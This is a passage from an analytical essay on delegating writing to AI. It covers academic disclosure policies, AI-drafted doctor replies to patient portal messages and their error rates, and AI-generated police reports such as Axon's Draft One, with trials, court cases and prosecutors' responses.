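*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 Americans judged researchers who had delegated part of their work to either a PhD student or a language model. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable and expected less accurate results from it. However, they weren't told how the researcher had checked the output, and scientists might have judged differently.

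Mirończuk proposes that an author must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in her contribution, which a disclosure statement can't establish. He separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, where the output shapes what the author decides or concludes. Asking AI for possible references is routine if the author assesses each one and, when it matters, searches for more. It becomes cognitive delegation if she relies on the list to determine which research counts.

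### What researchers accept and what publishers allow

Researchers' opinions depend heavily on the task. Mirończuk reports that in *Nature*'s 2025 survey of 5,229 academics, more than 90% accepted AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions. Respondents were more divided about using it to generate text. More than 60% opposed having AI write an initial peer review, but 57% would let it assist a human reviewer, for instance by answering questions about the manuscript.

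Computer scientists make similar distinctions about disclosure. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026), 109 of them rated how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. They thought disclosure was usually necessary when AI had generated synthetic data, developed a theoretical model or proposed a hypothesis. They thought it was "sometimes" necessary for drafting parts of a paper, and "rarely" for improving readability or finding relevant literature. They considered disclosure less necessary when a person had done most of the work and closely checked the rest.

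Official rules vary more than these opinions do:

- **No AI contribution.** Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that they haven't used generative AI for content, style or citations. The journal may publicly retract articles that break the rule.
- **No AI writing.** University of Chicago Press' *AI Guidelines*, revised in October 2026, prohibit authors of its books from using AI to write or rewrite text or generate arguments. Authors may use it for online research, formatting citations and surface-level grammar.
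- **Full disclosure.** Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, require authors in the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose any use of AI and the tasks involved.
- **Disclosure with an exemption.** ESA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, for the Ecological Society of America's journals, requires disclosure of AI writing but exempts tools for spelling, grammar and general editing.

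Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Twenty-one of these refer to or quote the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, which permits AI-generated text, tables and even citations if authors fully disclose them. Jones could therefore send her paper to one of those conferences, but she couldn't use the same method for a Chicago book. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* rejects AI-generated papers mainly because the tools can't take responsibility. That reason doesn't obviously exclude Jones, who takes responsibility herself.

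Many authors don't disclose their use of AI. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Authors declared using AI writing tools in only 76 of them, although 70% of journals had rules about it. By contrast, Goldsmith-Pinkham's *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) puts AI writing at between 25% and 50% of economics working papers in summer 2026.

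Confusion and fear both discourage researchers from disclosing AI use. Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, in which 74% were unclear about what to disclose and 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work.

Researchers who disclose their use of AI tend to mention the least controversial uses. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a survey in which 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for generating drafts, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In a small sample of published disclosures, about 80% were for proofreading and editing and 3.5% for generating text, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers are less likely to disclose generating text, which readers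 would most like to know about.

### Whether purpose and credit explain the rules better

The stakes explain some of these judgements. Computer scientists want to know about synthetic data because it affects whether they can rely on the results, and a medical paper with false results could harm patients. But the stakes don't explain Chicago's rules for books very well. They let an author use AI for online research, where it might invent or misdescribe a source, but not to reword a paragraph she wrote herself. Ease of checking doesn't explain the difference either, because she could check the reworded paragraph against the original in a minute.

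Whether AI help is acceptable in scholarly work depends largely on what the author gets credit for. Readers assume that the sentences and arguments in a scholar's book are hers, but don't much care how she found her sources or formatted the bibliography. Researchers accept AI translation more readily than generated text because a translated paper still contains the author's ideas.

But credit doesn't explain the rule for students, because the purpose of an essay is to make them think. A student who writes "ChatGPT wrote this essay" at the top of the page has been honest but still hasn't done the exercise. Peer review is similar, because an editor asks for the reviewer's own assessment, and a generated report doesn't provide one even if the reviewer labels it correctly.

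A text's purpose also helps explain why the rules differ between fields. Readers of a clinical trial mainly want the result, so it matters less who wrote the sentences. Hurshman and colleagues accept that in poetry and fiction, finding the words is a large part of what an author does. Philosophy is in between, and its editors disagree about how much of the work is the writing itself.

The two considerations can also conflict. In the comments on the *Ethics* policy, the philosopher Martin Peterson imagined an urgent moral problem that could be solved only with an argument too complex for any human to follow in full. An AI checks that the argument is valid, and the philosopher who wrote the paper lists it as a co-author. *Ethics* would not consider the paper, because it doesn't allow AI authors. She could remove the AI's name and disclose its help, but she still couldn't defend every step herself,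 as Mirończuk's test requires. That seems a poor reason to reject the paper if a philosophy journal's only purpose is to solve such moral problems, but it is a good reason if the journal also exists to publish reasoning that people can understand and answer for.

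## Doctors' replies to patients

Doctors often can't tell whether a reply will be low-stakes or high-stakes until they have read the patient's whole message, because a request for more tablets may also describe an emergency. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. More than 100 health systems use AI to help staff answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

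### How the drafting works

Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the clinic's medical records. When a message arrives, software passes it to a language model along with part of the patient's record. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) lists the patient's name, the department, the last clinical note and earlier messages in the exchange among the data available at that point. The model drafts a reply, which the doctor can send unchanged, edit, or replace with their own.

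This delegates a lot to the AI, which supplies both the content and the wording before the doctor has thought about the message.

### When nobody knows the stakes yet

The stakes of a doctor's reply depend on what the patient's message says, so they are harder to judge in advance than the stakes of an invitation to a team event. For example, a man might ask his doctor to renew his ibuprofen and mention that his stools have turned black. The request is routine, but ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, and black stools are a sign of it. Someone has to read the whole message and know what that detail means to see that the stakes are high. That person has then done most of the work of replying, since telling him to stop the tablets and go to hospital takes one line.

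Messages that describe a medical hazard aren't rare. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, after messages only about appointments, bills or refills had been removed. They found a hazard, such as a child's overdose or a problem in pregnancy, in 165 of them (8.2%). At that rate, a doctor who answered 30 such messages a day would see two or three that described a hazard. The rate is probably lower in most clinics, because these patients visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid nationally.

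Sometimes even a careful reading doesn't show how high the stakes are. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft said the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

That example comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special training or instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. The models tended to answer where a clinician would have asked a question, and a confident answer can make a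 message look more routine than it is.

A clinic that treated every message as high-stakes could not use AI drafts at all under the strict stakes rule, even though 11 in 12 messages in Basu and colleagues' sample described no hazard. If it treated every message as a typical one, the message from the man with black stools would get only as much care as a refill request. At the New York health system in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. This approach relies on the doctor to notice which messages are dangerous.

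### What could happen if doctors sent the drafts unedited

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 simulation at a Boston hospital. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six other oncologists wrote replies as they normally would, and later edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send.

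In 11 of their 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. GPT-4 usually had its medical facts right, so a high score on a medical exam wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The difficulty of judging urgency also makes a rule based on stakes hard to apply here.

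The drafts also seem to have changed the doctors' advice. When doctors edited GPT-4's drafts, the results were much closer in content to the drafts than to the replies doctors wrote unaided. The drafts told patients to come in for an examination less often than the doctors' own replies did, and more often explained how to manage at home. The edited versions were also close to the drafts in length, averaging 160 words, compared with 169 for the drafts and 34 for the doctors' own replies.

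Doctors also agreed with one another more when they started from an AI draft. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on clinical content rose from 0.10 to 0.52. Patients might benefit if their treatment depended less on which doctor answered. But if doctors agree because they all read the same draft, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the draft is right. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's judgement as well as its phrasing.

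### Why a doctor's review can miss the error

GPT-4 is now old, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. A second simulation is less dated because it tested the doctors rather than the model. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI drafts to review, four of which contained a serious error. One draft misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

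Medical Economics reports that at least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four doctors must have edited each draft without correcting its error. The amount of editing is thus a poor measure of how well doctors check drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them, but this is reassuring only if their edits corrected the errors.

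Some of these doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. But at most 35% of them caught any given error. In the expert report example, which used invented figures, a check had to catch 70% of errors just to match an expert working alone. Ninety percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

Biro and colleagues blame automation bias, among other things. Researchers first described this tendency in aviation. In a 1999 laboratory study of a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't point out and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A draft about stomach bugs can lead a doctor to make both mistakes, because it doesn't mention diabetes and it offers an explanation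 that fits some of the child's symptoms.

Expertise only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. People might grow suspicious of a real product that was wrong this often, so the exact figures may not apply to clinics.

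A clinic can't assume that a better model makes patients safer, because better drafts could make doctors less watchful. As an invented example, suppose the share of drafts with a harmful error falls from one in 25 to one in 100, but the doctor, who now rarely finds anything wrong, catches one error in five instead of four in five. Patients then receive just as many harmful replies as before. A large enough improvement in the drafts would still outweigh any loss of attention.

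The graded stakes rule assumes that people check more carefully when more is at stake. But a doctor who doesn't yet know that a message signals danger has no reason to slow down, and a draft that treats the message as routine encourages her to reply quickly. She is also short of time, which is why the clinic bought the software. A second AI could help, since it doesn't get tired. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* describes one that reads the message, the draft and data from the record, then reports and classifies any errors it finds. But this checker may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the draft.

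### Whether the drafts save time

A doctor who checks a draft properly has to read the patient's message, consult the record and then read the draft. Drafts are therefore unlikely to save much time, and in most field studies they haven't. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, those with AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used the draft as a starting point in 58% of cases. They wrote faster when they did, but spent longer reading first, so the total time was about the same.

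The 75 staff in the New York study used only 19.4% of the drafts, though patients got their replies 6.76% sooner. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes the latest results, in which clinicians using AI drafts also replied faster but did no less work after hours.

The extra reading time may benefit patients if doctors spent it checking. Computer logs can't show whether they did, because thinking hard about a symptom looks the same in the logs as struggling through 169 words.

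Doctors may also value the drafts for reasons other than speed. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-week pilot at Stanford. Clinicians used about 20% of the drafts and replied no faster, but their average score for the burden of the work fell from 61.31 to 47.26, as *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* notes. Making an exhausting job feel lighter has some value, although the work may feel lighter partly because the doctor is thinking less.

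Newer models have improved the drafts only modestly. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best one they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on what a good reply covers, would spare a clinician about 26% of the editing. Much of the remaining editing reflects doctors' disagreement about what to tell patients rather than AI error, so even a sound draft can need rewriting. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it spared the second clinician only 24% of the editing.

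Routine messages can take doctors more time to edit overall than serious ones. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that drafts interpreting clinical information took the most time each, but drafts about scheduling took the most time in total because doctors had to edit them so often.

### The case for a fuller and kinder reply

Without an AI draft, patients often get a rushed reply from a tired doctor. The oncologists' 34-word replies were too short to explain much, whereas GPT-4's drafts more often included an explanation of the problem and instructions for what to do if it got worse. If a patient recognises a warning sign because the AI included it, the longer reply may have prevented harm. Chen and colleagues considered most of the drafts acceptable and low-risk.

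*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study in which health professionals compared answers from a chatbot and from physicians to 195 questions from a public online forum. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations and rated its answers as empathetic 9.8 times as often as the physicians'. However, these professionals weren't the patients, and the chatbot's answers were much longer.

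Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Members read replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 had written the others. Some replies carried a note crediting them to a doctor or to AI, sometimes falsely, and others had no note.

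Participants were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI replies and 75.6% of the human ones. On a five-point scale, the AI replies scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for making people feel cared for. Labeling a reply as written by AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a doctor as the author. This penalty is small compared with the one for AI-assisted apologies, perhaps because patients mainly want useful advice.

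Cavalier and colleagues expected people to mind AI-written replies less when they were about a medication refill than when they were about a possible cancer, which would fit the idea that AI is more acceptable when the stakes are lower. They found no evidence of this difference, though they say their sample may have been too small to detect it.

These ratings can't show whether AI replies are safe. Physicians had checked the AI's answers for accuracy before anyone rated them, and patients often can't tell when a reply has missed something. The man with black stools might be very satisfied with a warm reply that advised him to take ibuprofen with food but missed the possible bleeding.

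Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure even though it makes patients slightly less satisfied, because patients have a right to know where medical advice comes from and already have less power than their doctors. The most popular of five possible notices said that the doctor had written the message with the support of automated tools. That description is fair if the doctor assessed the problem herself, but if she only glanced at the draft before approving it, the description implies thinking that she didn't do.

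### Whether AI can find the urgent messages first

Staff often answer messages in the order they arrive, so a message about an emergency may wait behind a dozen refill requests. Triage software could move that message to the top, and might also provide the estimate of the stakes required to apply the rule.

In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick the more urgent of two messages and used the models to sort an inbox. On real messages from one hospital, the most accurate model was right for 77% of pairs, including 92% of those that differed greatly in urgency and 72% of those that were close. Clinicians still read everything, so a wrong choice delays a reply but doesn't replace a doctor's judgement. Gatto and colleagues compare messages in pairs partly because clinicians in different specialties and places disagree about what counts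 as urgent.

Finding every dangerous message is harder. Basu and colleagues tested models on real messages and instructed them to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. GPT-5.5 found 53 of the 165 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 found 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found three. A clinic that used any of these three to decide which replies needed a doctor's attention would have missed at least two-thirds of the hazards. Each model saw a single message and couldn't ask a question, and later models may do better. ChatGPT's triage decisions were almost perfect in *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, but that early study used a much older model and invented messages to kidney doctors.

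Basu and colleagues could catch more hazards by flagging more messages. One screening tool caught 85.5% of the hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Flagging 729 at random would have caught about 73% of the hazards. The 271 messages the tool cleared included 12 hazards, or one in 23, compared with one in 12 among all messages. Basu and colleagues conclude that no tool they tested was accurate enough to work without a physician.

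A clinic can therefore use triage to decide which messages to read first, but not to decide which ones to skip. Triage also brings back automation bias, since a doctor may read a message less carefully if the software hasn't flagged it.

A clinic could instead have the doctor first read the message, decide what the patient should do and type a line or two, which AI would then turn into a fuller and kinder reply. She would know the stakes before she delegated anything, and could check the result against her own decision. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest something similar, in which the software prompts the clinician to consider a topic, such as a question about symptoms, but doesn't write the content. Either approach would probably save less typing than a complete draft, but complete drafts haven't saved doctors much time so far.

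## Police reports

A police officer usually knows how serious an incident was before she starts writing, whereas a doctor often has to read a patient's whole message to find out how serious it is. The officer knows whether anyone was hurt and whether she arrested anybody, and the law divides offences into misdemeanours and more serious felonies. A police department can therefore apply the stakes rule with a software setting.

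In April 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main American supplier of police body cameras, announced report-writing software called Draft One. By default, officers could use it only for minor incidents, and not for felonies or anything that ended in an arrest. Each department could turn this restriction off.

### How Draft One turns a recording into a report

An officer's body camera records an encounter, and Axon's software transcribes the audio. The officer enters the type of incident, its severity and whether she made an arrest. The software sends all this to a language model with Axon's instructions, and the model generates a narrative covering the background, what the officer and the suspect did, and the grounds for suspicion. The model was GPT-4 at the time of *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the first controlled trial of the software.

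*Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, who searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour and then got a draft report in eight seconds. Writing it himself would normally have taken 30 to 45 minutes. An Axon manager told the reporters that the company had turned down the model's "creativity dial" to keep it close to the facts. That probably means the program picks the most likely words more often, which should reduce random inventions but can't rule out errors.

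Draft One leaves gaps in square brackets where the officer should add details, and Axon says it also inserts deliberate errors for her to find. A department can require her to write a minimum amount of the text herself. She then signs a statement that she used Draft One, has reviewed and edited the report, and finds it consistent with her recollection. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that she can delete the bracketed gaps without filling them in, and that a bug let officers get round these safeguards at least three times.

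### What the microphone misses

Axon's Draft One works from sound alone. Axon also tried having AI describe the video, but decided the technology wasn't ready, partly because some of its descriptions of people were insensitive. If a man says he has been at home all evening while sweating and glancing at the back door, the software picks up only his words. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that such signs often matter more than what a person says, especially if the person is lying.

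Officers can reduce the problem by describing aloud what they see as they go. The police in the trial learned to do this in training, and an Oklahoma City captain expects his officers to become "more and more verbal". But an officer can't easily say in front of a suspect that she thinks he is lying, so she has to add that afterwards from memory.

An AI-written police report can misrepresent even the words a person said. EFF gives the example of someone who keeps saying "yeah" to show he is listening, which the software might report as agreement or even a confession.

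The recording can also preserve details that the officer has forgotten. Gilmore's draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore didn't remember hearing. Such a detail could help police find the suspects. But an officer can't honestly confirm a detail from memory if she doesn't remember it. She would have to play the recording again, which takes some of the time the software is supposed to save.

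### From minor incidents to felonies

Before trying Draft One, the Oklahoma City police showed it to local prosecutors, who advised caution with high-stakes criminal cases. The department then limited it to incidents with "no arrests, no felonies, no violent crimes". Within months of starting a pilot, officers in Lafayette, Indiana, could use it for any kind of case. Fort Collins, Colorado, also allowed every type of report, but officers found it worked badly in the downtown bar district because of the noise.

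The Oklahoma City, Lafayette and Fort Collins departments had the same product in the same year. Oklahoma City limited its use by the severity of the incident, and Fort Collins learned where it failed. Lafayette and Fort Collins both seem to have let officers use it for serious incidents without first spending long on minor ones.

Nobody knows how many departments have followed them, as the prosecutors' organisation Fair and Just Prosecution noted in *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). In September 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) still described a small but growing number in that state. But some departments now use AI for serious cases. Police in Gilbert, Arizona, adopted Draft One in autumn 2025, and in November 2026 an officer there used it for a report on an arrest for aggravated assault, a felony.

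There are several reasons to doubt that success with reports on minor incidents is good evidence of how well the software will handle felony reports. A cautious department might start with minor incidents and extend the software to felonies if all goes well, but that plan makes sense only with such evidence.

Serious incidents are harder to record and summarise. Quinn contrasts a brief conversation in the street with a detective's long interview, and a neighbour reporting something suspicious with a gang member who uses a lot of slang. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cites reports from Axon's customers that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and background radio chatter. A stabbing is likely to involve more of these than a bicycle theft.

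Errors in minor reports are also less likely to be discovered, because no defence lawyer goes through a report if nobody is charged. Suppose a department has used AI for 300 minor reports and hasn't heard of any harmful errors. If it would have heard of every such error, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1% (statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases). If it would have heard of only one in ten, the limit rises to about 10%.

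Minor cases teach officers how to operate the software and how noise affects it, but Quinn worries that officers check carefully while a tool is new and then become complacent. An officer who has approved dozens of accurate reports on lost property may approve her first AI report on a shooting too quickly because of automation bias, which also affects doctors.

### Whether the software saves time

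Axon's publicity for Draft One quoted an officer saying that his department's users spent 82% less time on reports. Adams and colleagues tested the claim in a preregistered trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. They timed 755 reports, from when the officer opened the form to when they submitted it.

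Draft One made no significant difference to the time spent on reports. The main analysis estimated a saving of about 30 minutes per report, but some extremely long reports made that figure very unreliable. The plausible range ran from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. A second analysis, which gave the longest reports less influence, put the saving at about 2%, with a likely range from 20% faster to 20% slower. The trial therefore rules out a saving anywhere near 82%, but not a modest one. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

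Adams and colleagues suggest two explanations. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, and the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to fill in separate entries for each witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One doesn't do.

The trial covered one department and an early version of the software, and Ian Adams, who led it, told KQED not to give it too much weight. But it does show why users' own estimates of the time they save should be treated with caution. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up survey, found that 48% of the officers who had used Draft One thought it had saved them time. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), a police chief in Heber City, Utah, says a report that used to take an hour can now take about ten minutes. He may be right about some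 reports, but nobody has tested his claim in a similar trial.

Manchester decided not to buy Draft One. Adams said on the podcast that Axon had quoted more than $500,000 for a package that included it, or 23% of what the department had left after paying its staff.

If AI saves no time, nothing in the formula for the net benefit of delegation offsets the effort of checking and the risk of extra errors. Draft One would then be worth using only if it made the reports better.

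### Whether the reports are better

Axon compared reports that officers wrote alone with reports drafted by Draft One. According to Adams and colleagues' summary of the study, the AI-drafted reports were more coherent and used better terminology, and were about as complete, neutral and objective as the others. Axon sells Draft One, and Adams and colleagues say the findings need independent verification. Supervisors in Manchester also noticed improvements, according to Boehme and colleagues.

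The independent test was less favourable. In a later experiment described as triple-blind, Adams and his co-authors recruited 92 police supervisors who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. The supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from the Manchester trial without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports were written with Draft One.

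The AI reports used longer words and were harder to read. The supervisors gave them about the same overall score as the other reports but rated them lower for accuracy. Adams told the ACLU that the difference was like moving a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The supervisors still approved about 22% of both kinds, and they did no better than chance when they guessed which reports involved AI.

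The accuracy result is worth taking seriously, but it is weaker than it first appears. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time on a single rating, but the supervisors rated six qualities, so it was more likely to appear on at least one of them. The AI reports scored lower on all six, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times if the ratings were independent. They aren't, because a supervisor who distrusts a report will probably mark it down for usefulness too. With only 20 AI reports, a few bad ones could have made much of the difference. The supervisors also hadn't been at the scenes, so they were rating how accurate a report seemed.

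The supervisors' approvals are more worrying for departments that rely on a supervisor as the second check. The supervisors rated the AI reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that can't use the video, but approved them just as often. Adams and his co-authors conclude that supervisors need training in what a good report contains, since they can't be expected to detect AI.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies AI police reports, told Murphy and O'Brien that reports officers write without AI have flaws too, and that it was an open question which kind was more reliable. To answer it, researchers would have to check both kinds against the footage and count the errors, including omissions.

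### The officer who became a frog

In January 2026, Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* brought wide attention to an AI report from Heber City that said an officer had turned into a frog. The officer's body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. The department was testing Draft One and a cheaper rival called Code Four, and it isn't clear which one wrote the report. The story first appeared in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, which quotes Sergeant Rick Keel as saying that the episode taught the department the importance of correcting the reports.

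This error was harmless because nobody could believe it. The same fault could produce a believable error if the television were showing a crime drama. Suppose an officer attends a family argument while a character on the screen shouts, "I'll kill you." A report that attributed the threat to the husband would look ordinary, and an officer who was upstairs with the wife might not know it was wrong.

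Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, found a plausible error of this kind. In a September 2024 memo that GeekWire published, they told police that an otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. Daniel Clark, the senior prosecutor who wrote the memo, thought a busy officer could easily miss such a mistake. She would then have sworn to something false, which could damage the case and her credibility in every later case.

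The King County office therefore decided not to accept police narratives written with the help of AI. This is the strict version of the stakes rule, which treats every police report as high-stakes, whether it concerns a homicide or a stolen bicycle. Clark left open the possibility that better products would change the decision. Axon replied that its software keeps strictly to the transcript and that an officer has to edit, review and approve every report.

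Heber City kept using AI, and its choice of product may have depended partly on which purchases needed the city council's approval. According to the AI Incident Database, the police chief would have needed that approval to spend about $30,000 a year on Draft One, but not to spend $6,000 to $8,000 on Code Four.

### Drafts that nobody keeps

An officer who says in court that AI made a mistake in a report may have no way to prove it. EFF found in 2025 that Axon's Draft One didn't save its original draft. Officers copied the text into their department's records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company had designed it that way to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

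Another Axon employee compared this with using a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The comparison would be fair if the officer had written all the versions. But with Draft One, Axon's software writes the first version, and nobody can see what the officer changed without comparing that version with the final report.

The missing drafts also make it hard for departments to learn from experience. EFF asked Lafayette for a list of its AI reports, but the department said it couldn't produce one. It allowed officers to use Draft One for every kind of case, but without a list, it couldn't check whether the serious reports contained more errors than the minor ones. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a disclosure in each AI report, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.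 It still couldn't tell from that search which sentences the officers had written.

Adams also says on the podcast that the text of a report depends on the transcript, the vendor's instructions and the underlying model, but the department can see only the transcript. He thinks officers and the public have a strong claim to see the instructions, because the report can affect whether somebody goes to prison.

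### Disclosure laws and doubtful judges

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose AI use in reports, and California became the second in October 2025. California's law also requires an audit trail that identifies who used the AI, according to The Good Men Project. Before the bill passed, EFF wrote that it would require departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report, which Draft One couldn't do at the time.

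Two cases in Maricopa County, Arizona, show how little a judge can learn from a disclosure if nobody can see the draft. In October 2026, a state trooper stopped a man who was allegedly driving at about 100 miles an hour in Phoenix. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a note that it had been "generated with assistance from Truleo AI", a competitor of Draft One, and that all the facts came from the officer (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

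The court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, released the man. He said he couldn't tell whether AI had written some or all of the allegations, so he couldn't decide whether there was probable cause, the reasonable basis the law requires for an arrest. He didn't identify any error in the report. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) notes that the case could still go ahead, but the man didn't appear at his next court date.

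A lawyer for the state police said that troopers must check each draft against the footage and a supervisor must review it. If the trooper checked this one, he may have had excellent grounds for every sentence. But Fenzel couldn't see whether the trooper had done so. Fenzel might have found the answer to his question in the original draft with the trooper's changes marked.

On 10 November, an official in the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police departments a suggested disclosure about AI use, according to Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026). The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes the wording. Officers would state that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for things like grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.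 The prosecutors admitted that they didn't yet know what judges wanted.

That statement fits an officer who writes her own report and has AI tidy it up. But Draft One writes the first version and selects which parts of a conversation to include, so an officer who signed the statement after using it would give the court a misleading account of how she wrote the report.

Two days after the email, police in Gilbert arrested a woman whose relatives said she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. Police used Draft One to write the felony report on her arrest. Fenzel found no probable cause for aggravated assault, mainly because the report had too little information about whether the alleged victim reasonably feared immediate injury. He found probable cause for two misdemeanours, but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much AI had contributed.

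The report's gap may have had nothing to do with AI, since it also stated that the woman made no specific threats and didn't move towards the other person. But fear often shows in a face or a step backwards, which an audio recording can't capture. The same report was good enough for the lesser charges but not for the felony, and Rudner's argument about evidence implies that a court should treat it that way.

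Other prosecutors have been less specific. In September 2026, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, told police who were turning to AI for their reports to "be cautious".

### When a minor report becomes important

A severity setting sorts incidents by how serious they are on the day they happen. Suppose a woman calls the police because a former boyfriend has been sitting in his car outside her house. He leaves when the officer arrives. Nobody is hurt or arrested, so Axon's default setting allowed AI for this kind of report. Eight months later he is charged with murdering her, and the report becomes evidence of what she said about him. It matters a great deal whether she said he had threatened her or only that she was afraid he might.

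By then, the error may be very hard to correct. No one can ask the woman, and many departments delete footage of minor incidents after some months, so the report may be the only record left. Quinn mentions cases that go cold for four or five years, and the investigator must then rely on a report about events she never saw.

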